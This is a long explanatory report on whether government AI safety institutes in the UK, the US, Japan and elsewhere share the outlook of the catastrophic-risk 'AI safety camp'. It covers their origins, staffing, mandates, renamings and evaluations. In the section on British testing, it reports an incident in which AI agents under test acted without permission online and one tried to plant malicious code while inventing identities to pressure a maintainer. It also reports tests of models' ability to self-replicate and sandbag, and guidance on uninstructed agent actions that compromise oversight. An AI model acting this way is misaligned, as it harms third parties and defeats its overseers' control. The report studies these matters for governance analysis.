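# Do AI safety institutes outside the UK and US share the AI safety camp's identity?

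## What is the AI safety camp, and how can one tell whether a government institute belongs to it?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI. Its evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union followed, some by founding a new body and others by giving the work to an existing one.

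The "AI safety camp" consists of the researchers, funders and organisations whose first concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse. Such harm might come from AI-aided weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Observers often count the British and American institutes as part of the camp. It is harder to tell whether other institutes belong, because the camp has no membership list and governments write about AI in terms so broad that almost anyone could agree with them.

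### Two camps and a disputed line

Research on the harms of AI has two large branches, safety and ethics, which Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) call "two dominant yet divisive camps" in *Studying People to Study AI*.

The safety camp grew up mostly outside universities. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces it to the early 2000s and to people who brought ideas such as effective altruism and longtermism to AI. Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with limited money and time, and longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made much of the early argument that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human history. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller,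 2025), the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into an engineering agenda. Its problems included systems that earn their reward without doing the intended task, and systems whose work people cannot easily check.

Money followed, some of it in 2022 from the Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which soon went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues call the result an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the news site Transformer, suggests that by building its own intellectual world the camp left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. The camp's central fear reached a wide public in May 2023, when more than 350 researchers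 and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

The AI ethics camp starts from present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy. Its early studies of systems already in use found that face-analysis software made more errors on some groups than on others, and that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care. Silva and Oduro (2026) cite both cases in *Whose Safety?*. Two conferences for the field began in 2018. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation in the safety camp, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Within days, four prominent critics objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru,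 Bender and colleagues, 2023) that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They also called longtermism a "dangerous ideology".

Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, which holds that attention and money spent on a speculative extinction do not go to people AI is harming now. The other side complains that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" give engineers nothing specific to build.

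The depth of the division is disputed, and the evidence is mixed. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two camps. Yet in the same data, roughly half the authors with at least two papers count as "mixed" because their papers contain terms from both fields. That is a loose standard, but it suggests that researchers in the two camps are separated more by who they work with than by what they study.

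*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classified 3,555 papers by how they treat the other field. Of these, 95.4% did not engage with it substantially, and only 32 papers set out to discredit it. The loud public quarrel between the fields is nearly absent from the research literature. The study also found that both fields work on problems such as opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and that they share tools such as red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

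In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A study of biased hiring software would therefore count. They contrast this with the Catastrophic Conception, which reserves the term for work on disasters from future systems, and argue that many people in the field profess the broad view but work by the narrow one. Their definition has a good deal to recommend it as a proposal for how to use the term, but it doesn't help describe who works with whom, because it doesn't separate the camp from other researchers who study AI harms. The co-authorship figures indicate that the camp does exist as a distinct group.

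Members of the camp also disagree with one another. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition than expected to the standard story of a takeover by misaligned AI. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some writers treat alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, as a separate, third camp. Belief in a machine takeover is therefore too narrow a test of membership, but members share a ranking of concerns that puts catastrophe first.

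The dispute matters in practice for government institutes. Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. They name government safety institutes, along with frontier developers and research nonprofits, among the bodies that now decide which risks matter and what evidence counts. If they are right, the institutes have brought one community's priorities into government. But they measured publications and did not examine any institute.

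### The institute model and its origin at Bletchley

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 2 November, the second day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government gave it a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, do basic research on safety and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not act as a regulator or certify any system as safe. The institute wrote on its first anniversary that there had been "no playbook for what an AI Safety Institute should be".

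The 28 countries and the EU at the summit agreed on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its main subject was frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. A smaller meeting on the second day mattered more for the spread of institutes. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU met with ten technology companies. The governments planned to invest, "depending on their circumstances", in public capacity to test frontier models, and Britain offered to help others build theirs. Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada, France and the EU all attended. All six therefore received the idea at the same time and in the same British wording, which left each free to decide how to interpret it.

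Japan opened an institute in February 2024, and the EU launched its AI Office at about the same time. Canada promised C$50 million in April. In May, Singapore designated its existing Digital Trust Centre as its safety institute, two French public research bodies agreed on a joint evaluation programme, and Korea announced an institute at the follow-up summit in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, recorded the nickname "Bletchley effect" for these launches. The Seoul summit also produced the plan for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AI Data & Analytics Network's *Australia forms new institute to strengthen AI safety* later reported plans for an Australian body that would begin work in early 2026.

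*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, October 2024) was the first careful attempt to classify these institutes, most of which were then less than a year old. It groups those of the UK, the US and Japan as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that had a clear brief for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. Their main activity was evaluation, and their work on research, standards and international cooperation grew out of it. The paper treats the institutes of the EU, Singapore, Canada and France as variants of this type.

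| Jurisdiction | Main activities | Funding, as known in October 2024 | Place in the typology |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 | First wave |
| US | Evaluations, standards | $10 million for 2024/25 | First wave |
| Japan | Evaluations, standards | Unclear | First wave |
| EU | Codes of practice, regulation, evaluations | €46.5 million to set up | Same period, but distinct |
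| Singapore | Research | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | Potentially similar to the first wave |
| Canada | Evaluations | C$50 million | Potentially similar to the first wave |
| France | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear | Potentially a new trend |

Korea is missing because its institute did not yet exist. The EU AI Office differed because it enforces a law, and France differed because its government put innovation ahead of safety. Araujo and colleagues thought France might begin a second wave that would appeal to developing countries more interested in AI's benefits.

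The typology sorts institutes by legal form and function, not by conviction, so an institute can have the same legal form as the British one but share little of its outlook. Japan's institute, for example, met every formal criterion for the first wave, but Japan had announced that the institute would do no research and development, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to work "downstream", using tests that others had designed.

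### Five marks

One can judge where an institute stands relative to the camp by its stated purpose, the risks it tests for, its people, its funding and partners, and how it describes itself, although one can misread any of them.

An institute's stated purpose is the job its government gave it, and the evidence for it is in founding papers, laws, budgets and ministers' speeches. These texts are easy to find but hard to use as evidence, because officials write them to leave nobody out. The British founding paper set four priorities for evaluation: capabilities that could help an attacker, societal impacts such as biased outputs and discrimination, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Researchers from either camp could find work in that list. In the Bletchley declaration, governments likewise called fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" in one paragraph and warned of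 "catastrophic" harm in the next. A mention of a risk is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is stronger when a government ranks that risk above others by using it to justify the institute's existence, rather than only including it in a list.

What an institute tests is stronger evidence than its mandate, because testing takes staff time and money. This evidence comes from evaluation reports, benchmarks and joint exercises with other institutes. In May 2024 the UK institute reported on cyberattacks, expert-level chemistry and biology, autonomous action by AI agents, and how easily users could get round safeguards. Societal impacts, one of its four founding priorities, had no separate heading in the list that Araujo and colleagues reproduce. A single progress update cannot prove neglect, but an observer should look for such gaps between purpose and practice.

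Published tests also give an incomplete picture of an institute's priorities. Work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards draws on secret information, so an institute may do more of it than it reports. An institute concerned about loss of control may still mostly test chatbots if it has too few specialists or no pre-deployment access, meaning a developer's permission to test a model before release.

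The criteria for belonging to the camp could also be too strict. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, only 28 dealt with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most concerned interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), red teaming or training methods. The camp publishes much of its work outside conferences, so the count understates its interest in catastrophe. Even so, a rule that admitted only institutes that test for loss of control would, if applied to papers, exclude most of the camp's own conference work.

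Careers are probably the most direct sign of membership. Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that gains influence as its members take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and a government institute is another place they can work. Staff lists, former employers and co-authored papers all help show these ties. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, known for a proposal in which AI systems debate each other before a human judge. But such hires can also reflect a shortage of skilled people. Araujo and colleagues write that safety evaluation took off in late 2022 and early 2023, in companies and a few nonprofits, so a government that wanted this skill a year later, for whatever reason, had few places to recruit from. A well-known researcher also attracts more notice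 than the civil servants who may set the institute's agenda.

Grants are a good clue to whether a private research group belongs to the camp, because the camp's funders overlap, but they are a poor clue for a public institute, whose money comes from the treasury. In 2024 the US institute had $10 million for the year, while Canada had promised C$50 million to an institute that did not yet exist, but this difference doesn't show which government was more worried about AI. An institute's partners are more informative, though they need careful interpretation. When Britain launched its institute, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed the US, Singapore and Google DeepMind as partners, but diplomacy and commerce would have produced those partnerships anyway. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that the US institute's consortium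 had over 200 members from industry, universities and civil society, so membership is weak evidence of belonging to the camp. A partnership counts for more when the institute gives an outside group money, staff or a say in the design of a test.

Self-description is how an institute and its staff present themselves in its name, website, research agenda and leaders' talks. The name is the least reliable part. Araujo and colleagues counted several bodies as AI safety institutes even though they did not use the term, and the UK and US have both since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names (the British one is now the AI Security Institute). The meaning of "AI safety" also varies. CSIS observes that some people apply it only to the most advanced systems, others include weaker ones, and usage differs on whether it covers ethics and bias.

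Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people believe they use from the concept that governs their decisions. An institute's website is evidence of the concept it believes it uses, while its test reports and hiring are evidence of the concept that governs its decisions. Where they conflict, the test reports and hiring are more reliable.

### Two hard cases

A government laboratory can share one of the AI safety camp's priorities without belonging to the camp. A hypothetical defence laboratory, for example, tests frontier models for knowledge of chemical and biological weapons in order to prevent mass casualties. People in the camp would recognise its tests, which cover the hazards at the centre of frontier developers' own safety policies. But its staff are chemists and former weapons inspectors who have never read the camp's forums. The defence ministry funds it, its partners are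 intelligence agencies, and it describes its work as counter-proliferation. States worried about nerve gas long before anyone worried about language models, and the laboratory would apply the same scrutiny to mail-order DNA. It may also have no interest in loss of control over AI.

A hypothetical product-testing body checks whether customer-service chatbots treat ethnic groups alike. It red-teams them, runs its tests on Inspect, the UK institute's free software, sends people to the same workshops as the British evaluators and has "AI safety" in its name. Judged by partners and self-description, it looks closer to the camp than the laboratory does. Yet its purpose is fair treatment of customers and the risk it tests for is discrimination, which places it nearer the ethics camp or the older field of consumer protection. Its tools don't show which camp it belongs to, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh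 found red teaming in both safety and ethics papers.

These cases call for judging priorities and identity separately. An institute shares the camp's *priorities* if it puts catastrophic harm first in its purpose and testing. It shares the camp's *identity* if its staff come from the camp and return to it, if it chooses to work with the camp's organisations, and if it understands its task in the camp's terms. The defence laboratory shares many of the camp's priorities but none of its identity. An institute can also share the identity without the priorities, when researchers from the camp work under a ministry that mainly wants help with exports.

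Arguably only an institute's priorities matter for the quality of a given test, since a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever tests it, but the institute's identity affects whether the testing continues. A laboratory outside the camp will probably stop testing AI when its ministry loses interest. Staff who joined because they fear a catastrophe have their own reasons to continue, and colleagues outside government who will notice if they cannot. The distinction also matters to critics of the camp, because an institute that recruits from one small community may have let that community define safety without meaning to, while a government that chose for itself to test for bioweapons has not.

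Both judgements are matters of degree, and most real institutes will fall somewhere between the two imagined ones.

### The trouble with "non-Anglophone"

"Non-Anglophone" is an imprecise label for the institutes outside the UK and US. It fits Japan, Korea and France, but English is a main language of government in Singapore and Canada. Australia and Kenya, early members of the Network, would also count as English-speaking.

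Language also doesn't match the differences that observers recorded. Araujo and colleagues grouped Japan with the UK and the US and left Canada as a "potentially similar" case. They also thought the EU and Canada were unlikely to work at the forefront of evaluation except in partnership with the UK and the US, citing money, talent and access to the leading AI companies. Language may still matter somewhat, since the camp's forums and most of its research are in English, and a civil servant in Ottawa can join in more easily than one in Seoul. But the important comparison is with London and Washington, where governments built the first institutes and hired some of the camp's best-known researchers for them.

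## Did the UK and US institutes belong to the camp, and do they still?

The British institute belonged to the camp from its first months and largely still does. The American one always fitted less well, because the government placed a few of the camp's researchers inside an old standards agency. Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Since then the British institute has published more on loss of control, while the American one has lost two directors and drawn closer to the White House.

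### How the camp's researchers came to Whitehall

According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the British institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. But the government had announced its Foundation Model Taskforce some weeks earlier, with £100 million and a brief that emphasised British capability and the spread of AI as much as safety. The emphasis changed that summer. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the *Financial Times* in April against a race to "God-like AI". He was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the taskforce.

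The taskforce hired quickly, mostly from places where the camp was strong. UK AISI recorded that in its first 11 weeks the taskforce recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and formed an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the best-known voices on catastrophic risk. Leaders from OpenAI joined by October 2023 and others from Google DeepMind by February 2024. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer in May 2024, had worked on governance at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on alignment at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The taskforce also looked beyond the camp, recruiting from Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit whose founder had led work on machine-learning ethics at Twitter.

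Many of the institute's staff come from the security services and public health instead. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, and The New York Times described them as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These people resemble the staff of the imagined defence laboratory. They can agree with the alignment researchers on what to test, even if their reasons are quite different.

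The institute's choice of partners is clearer evidence of the camp's influence, because it gave some of them public money. It paid Epoch AI, a group that tracks and forecasts AI progress, to interview researchers about whether AI could automate AI research, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. In February 2026, the institute's Alignment Project chose 60 research projects to fund. The institute also measures AI's progress in hacking with a method from METR, a nonprofit that began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

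Its staff also use the camp's vocabulary. They publish on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and they test for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

### What the British institute tests

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, brings together two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards against misuse, and societal impacts.

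For chemistry and biology, the institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. On the biology set, models did worse than these experts in 2022, overtook them in 2024 and by 2025 scored up to 60% higher, which works out to about 61% correct.

Answering questions is very different from making a weapon, so the institute also set tasks closer to laboratory work. In one study, people without expertise wrote protocols for viral recovery, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for those with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute then confirmed in a laboratory that some protocols written by models could work. At that time, models still could not design a plasmid,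 a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

In the cyber tests, models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model able to finish tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. It also estimated that the longest tasks models could complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, were doubling in length about every eight months. In May 2026 the institute reported that this length was doubling faster.

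Safeguards had improved unevenly. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's defences as another's, although the two models came out only six months apart. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

A security agency could have commissioned all of these tests. The institute's work on loss of control is more distinctive. It gave models simplified versions of the steps a system would need to copy itself to other computers, and their success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when a tester told them to. These tests measured ability, and the institute had no evidence of a model trying to sandbag or copy itself unprompted.

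In July 2026, the institute accidentally obtained evidence of models misbehaving unprompted. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how AI agents it was testing acted without permission on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The institute had given the agents internet access and had not actively monitored them. It disclosed the incident, and in October it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. The institute repaired its test environment, where a conventional security agency might have stopped, and also examined the episode as an alignment failure, which is how the camp would see it.

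The work on societal impacts deals mainly with persuasion, emotional reliance and the use of AI in critical tasks such as moving money. The institute found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The 2023 founding paper gave discrimination as an example of societal harm, but the institute omitted it from its 2025 description of this area.

### An American institute inside a standards agency

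The United States put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and voluntary standards for industry. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had advised the Biden White House on economic policy and did not come from the camp. But the Commerce Department chose someone from the camp, Paul Christiano, as the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. He had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center.

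A month earlier, the technology site VentureBeat had reported that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment. They feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the agency's objectivity. VentureBeat relied on unnamed sources, so it is uncertain how many staff objected, and the appointment went ahead. The objection was to Christiano's community, which some of NIST's measurement scientists saw as outsiders with a creed, rather than to testing AI for dangerous abilities. The British government largely avoided this problem by building a new organisation, with researchers from the camp among its founders.

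The American institute's early work was nonetheless close to the camp's priorities. It drafted guidance on the misuse of "dual-use" foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that could also help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Trade groups commented on the draft, including SIIA, which submitted *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) on behalf of nearly 400 information companies. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. Late that year it and the British institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. The two governments had agreed in April to share model access and exchange experts.

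In 2024, the American institute had much the same priorities as the British one but only partly shared the camp's identity. A prominent member of the camp led the institute's technical work, but its director and host agency were from outside the camp.

### The renamings of 2025

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change. The institute could drop bias without changing its work much, because little of its published testing had ever dealt with bias.

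The institute's own dated list of its work makes it possible to check Kyle's promise.

| Area | Examples before the renaming | Examples after it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tests of leading models; a template for arguing that a model lacks attack skills | Simulated attacks on networks in many steps; comparisons of open and closed models |
| Chemistry and biology | Tests of leading models | Tests of data filtering as a safeguard in biological models |
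| Loss of control | Plans for safety cases on autonomy and loss of control | Tests of self-replication, sandbagging, sabotage and escape from test environments |
| Society and crime | A study of whether people want human-like AI | Studies of persuasion, fraud, child sexual abuse material and productivity at work |

The institute continued its work on weapons and cyberattacks and expanded its work on loss of control. Its first posts filed under "Control" date from April 2025, two months after the renaming. AI control is the study of safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get round them, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit in the camp, did much to establish it. The government probably would not have added this subject if it were turning away from the camp. The studies of crime and productivity fit the ministers' wishes better than the camp's, but they did not replace the older work. The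 institute also kept the word "safety", describing itself in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as an organisation for "AI safety and security research".

The US institute also nearly kept the word "safety" in its new name. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name, and a source who had seen an early draft of the announcement told Axios that the responsibilities were largely the same. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, chose "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" instead. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A few days earlier he had promised that "we're not going to regulate it", in remarks relayed by ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The institute had never had the power to regulate anything,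 so this promise did not reduce its powers.

The US centre stayed inside NIST and became industry's main point of contact for testing (NIST, 2025). It was still responsible for writing guidelines and making voluntary agreements with developers, according to a summary of the official announcement by SSTI, a science policy nonprofit. It was also meant to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure American dominance of international AI standards, tasks that had little to do with catastrophe.

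Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the core mission would continue under a new name. Wählisch sees the renaming as proof that a new administration can easily redirect an institute, because the revised mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and competitiveness. Both readings fit the announcement, which kept the old tasks and added new ones, so the centre's later work is a better guide to how much changed.

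### What the US centre does in late 2026

President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page that has since been updated, gives its title as "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". By mid-October the centre had its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Superintelligence" had long been the camp's word for a machine far more capable than people, but the administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so the new name alone does not show that the centre joined the camp in 2026.

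Under its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre must evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also assess foreign systems, including possible backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system) and covert influence. The mandate has no separate item for loss of control or discrimination.

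Some of the centre's recent work is nevertheless close to the camp's central concerns. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership with the centre that began in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right roughly half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's head of policy said that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject. In November the centre sought comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows, and it is a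 central measure in the camp's work on bioweapons.

Loss of control has also returned to the centre's work, under another name. In October the centre joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits or oversight. The definition excludes cases in which an outside attacker has tricked the agent or planted a backdoor in it. The three agencies are therefore preparing for models that exceed their instructions of their own accord, which the camp has worried about for two decades.

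The centre's published tests of particular models have a different emphasis. Those NIST lists from after the renaming are of Chinese systems: several from DeepSeek, two versions of Z.ai's GLM and, jointly with the British institute, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Testing a Chinese model for cyber skills can serve safety, but the US government also learns from it how far ahead American companies are. The centre's mandate commits it to one side of the contest between the two countries, on which the camp has no settled view.

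The centre also publishes less than it did. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) objected that the centre no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That is too strong, given the centre's October guidance and its assessment of a GLM model that Z.ai released in mid-August. But people outside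 government can now learn much less about how the centre judges American models.

The centre has had trouble keeping a leader. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI on how weaker systems might supervise stronger ones, became its director in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after being selected. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

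Christiano was still head of AI safety that July, according to Transformer, and two people familiar with the centre said it was testing frontier models as it always had. Transformer is not a neutral observer, because its main funder, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the camp. Its account of who works at the centre is therefore easier to trust than its praise for the centre's experts.

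Power over the centre has shifted towards the White House. In August the administration completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but disclosed neither the document nor its metrics, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money.

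### Has the yardstick moved?

These changes complicate any comparison with institutes abroad. If the US government has abandoned the priorities of 2023, a foreign institute could differ from the US centre because it has kept them. The evidence that those priorities have changed mostly concerns the centre's purpose and independence. Its mandate includes competing with China and defending American companies as well as preventing weapons attacks. Its political overseers removed a director who came from the camp within a week and restricted what the centre could publish. An institute in Ottawa or Singapore with a stable mandate and public reports on loss of control might well resemble the British institute of 2023 more than the US centre does.

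In Britain, names and speeches have changed more than testing. If anything, that understates the case, because the institute now does more work on loss of control than it did under its old name. The same claim is about half right for the United States. Work on cyberattacks and chemical weapons has continued there through two changes of name, and there is now also guidance on control incidents. But outsiders cannot see most of the US test results, which makes the testing weaker evidence of priorities.

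The word "demonstrable" in the American mandate may explain part of this pattern. In 2025 it seemed to exclude most work on loss of control, since the evidence for that risk still came mainly from forecasts and contrived experiments. By the autumn of 2026 agents had attacked real targets without instructions, and the same wording could cover the problem. The camp's distinctive claim has always been that governments should prepare for such failures before they happen. The British institute had begun to do so before these attacks, and it still shares the camp's outlook on this point. If the attacks are what brought the subject back in the US, the American centre adopted some of the same tests in response to events.

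Using 2023 as the standard is further complicated because the British founding paper included discrimination, which made it broader than the camp's own ranking of risks. When the UK set bias aside in 2025, it moved away from that paper and closer to the camp. An institute abroad that still tests chatbots for unfair treatment may therefore be closer to the founding paper than the UK institute is, but further from the camp.

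## What does Japan's institute mean by safety?

Japan's institute fits that description. Araujo and colleagues grouped it with the British and American institutes in 2024, but the Japanese institute's evaluation guide gives fairness, privacy and transparency the same standing as protection from physical harm. The government wants the institute to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Reforms since December 2025 have added testing for dangerous misuse to its tasks, but it is still building the means to do this.

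### A small office among many ministries

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered the creation of the institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. It opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. This history comes from the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, which also introduces the director, Akiko Murakami, as an executive and group chief data officer at SOMPO Holdings, an insurance group. Her post there is in business, not in the research community that worries about AI's most extreme dangers, though one appointment is weak evidence about a whole institute.

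The institute was built to coordinate. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes a framework in which the Cabinet Office works with 12 ministries and agencies, from defence and the police to health and agriculture, and with five public research and technology bodies. The ministries set policy and give directives to the institute, which has about 30 full-time and part-time staff and studies evaluation methods and standards. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and complains that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

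According to slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), its first tasks were to survey standards, tools for checking AI, technology against disinformation, and cybersecurity, to study how to carry out evaluations, and to work with its counterparts abroad. This was a more modest mandate than that of the British institute, which was to test advanced models.

### A vocabulary older than Bletchley

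Japan began its own international effort on AI six months before the British summit. As G7 chair in 2023, it proposed the Hiroshima AI Process at the group's May summit in that city. In December the G7 leaders approved a framework for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which included guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Japan spreads these ideas beyond the G7 through the process's Friends Group, which has 56 countries and regions by the Cabinet Office's count. So by the time the British idea of an institute reached Japan, the government already had a vocabulary for AI safety, in which trust was at least as prominent as catastrophe.

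The institute's definition of safety comes from the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two Japanese ministries wrote for companies that develop, provide or use AI. One of the institute's first projects compared these guidelines with NIST's risk management framework. In *AISIの活動紹介*, a slide presentation on the institute's work, Murakami (2026) describes this comparison as the foundation for the evaluation guide. Japan's early technical link with the United States was therefore based on NIST's work on trustworthy AI, and did not depend on the researchers from the AI safety camp whom the American institute was then recruiting.

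The institute published its evaluation guide in September 2024 and has revised it twice. In the official English translation, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (Version 1.10)* (2025), AI safety is a state with four parts:

- safety and fairness, to reduce the risks to society from the use of AI
- privacy protection, to prevent the misuse of personal data
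- security against weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside
- transparency, so that people can verify systems and get appropriate information about them

All four are based on a "human-centric" approach, which puts human rights and well-being first. The institute says the risks to society include physical, psychological and economic ones, citing the British founding paper of 2023.

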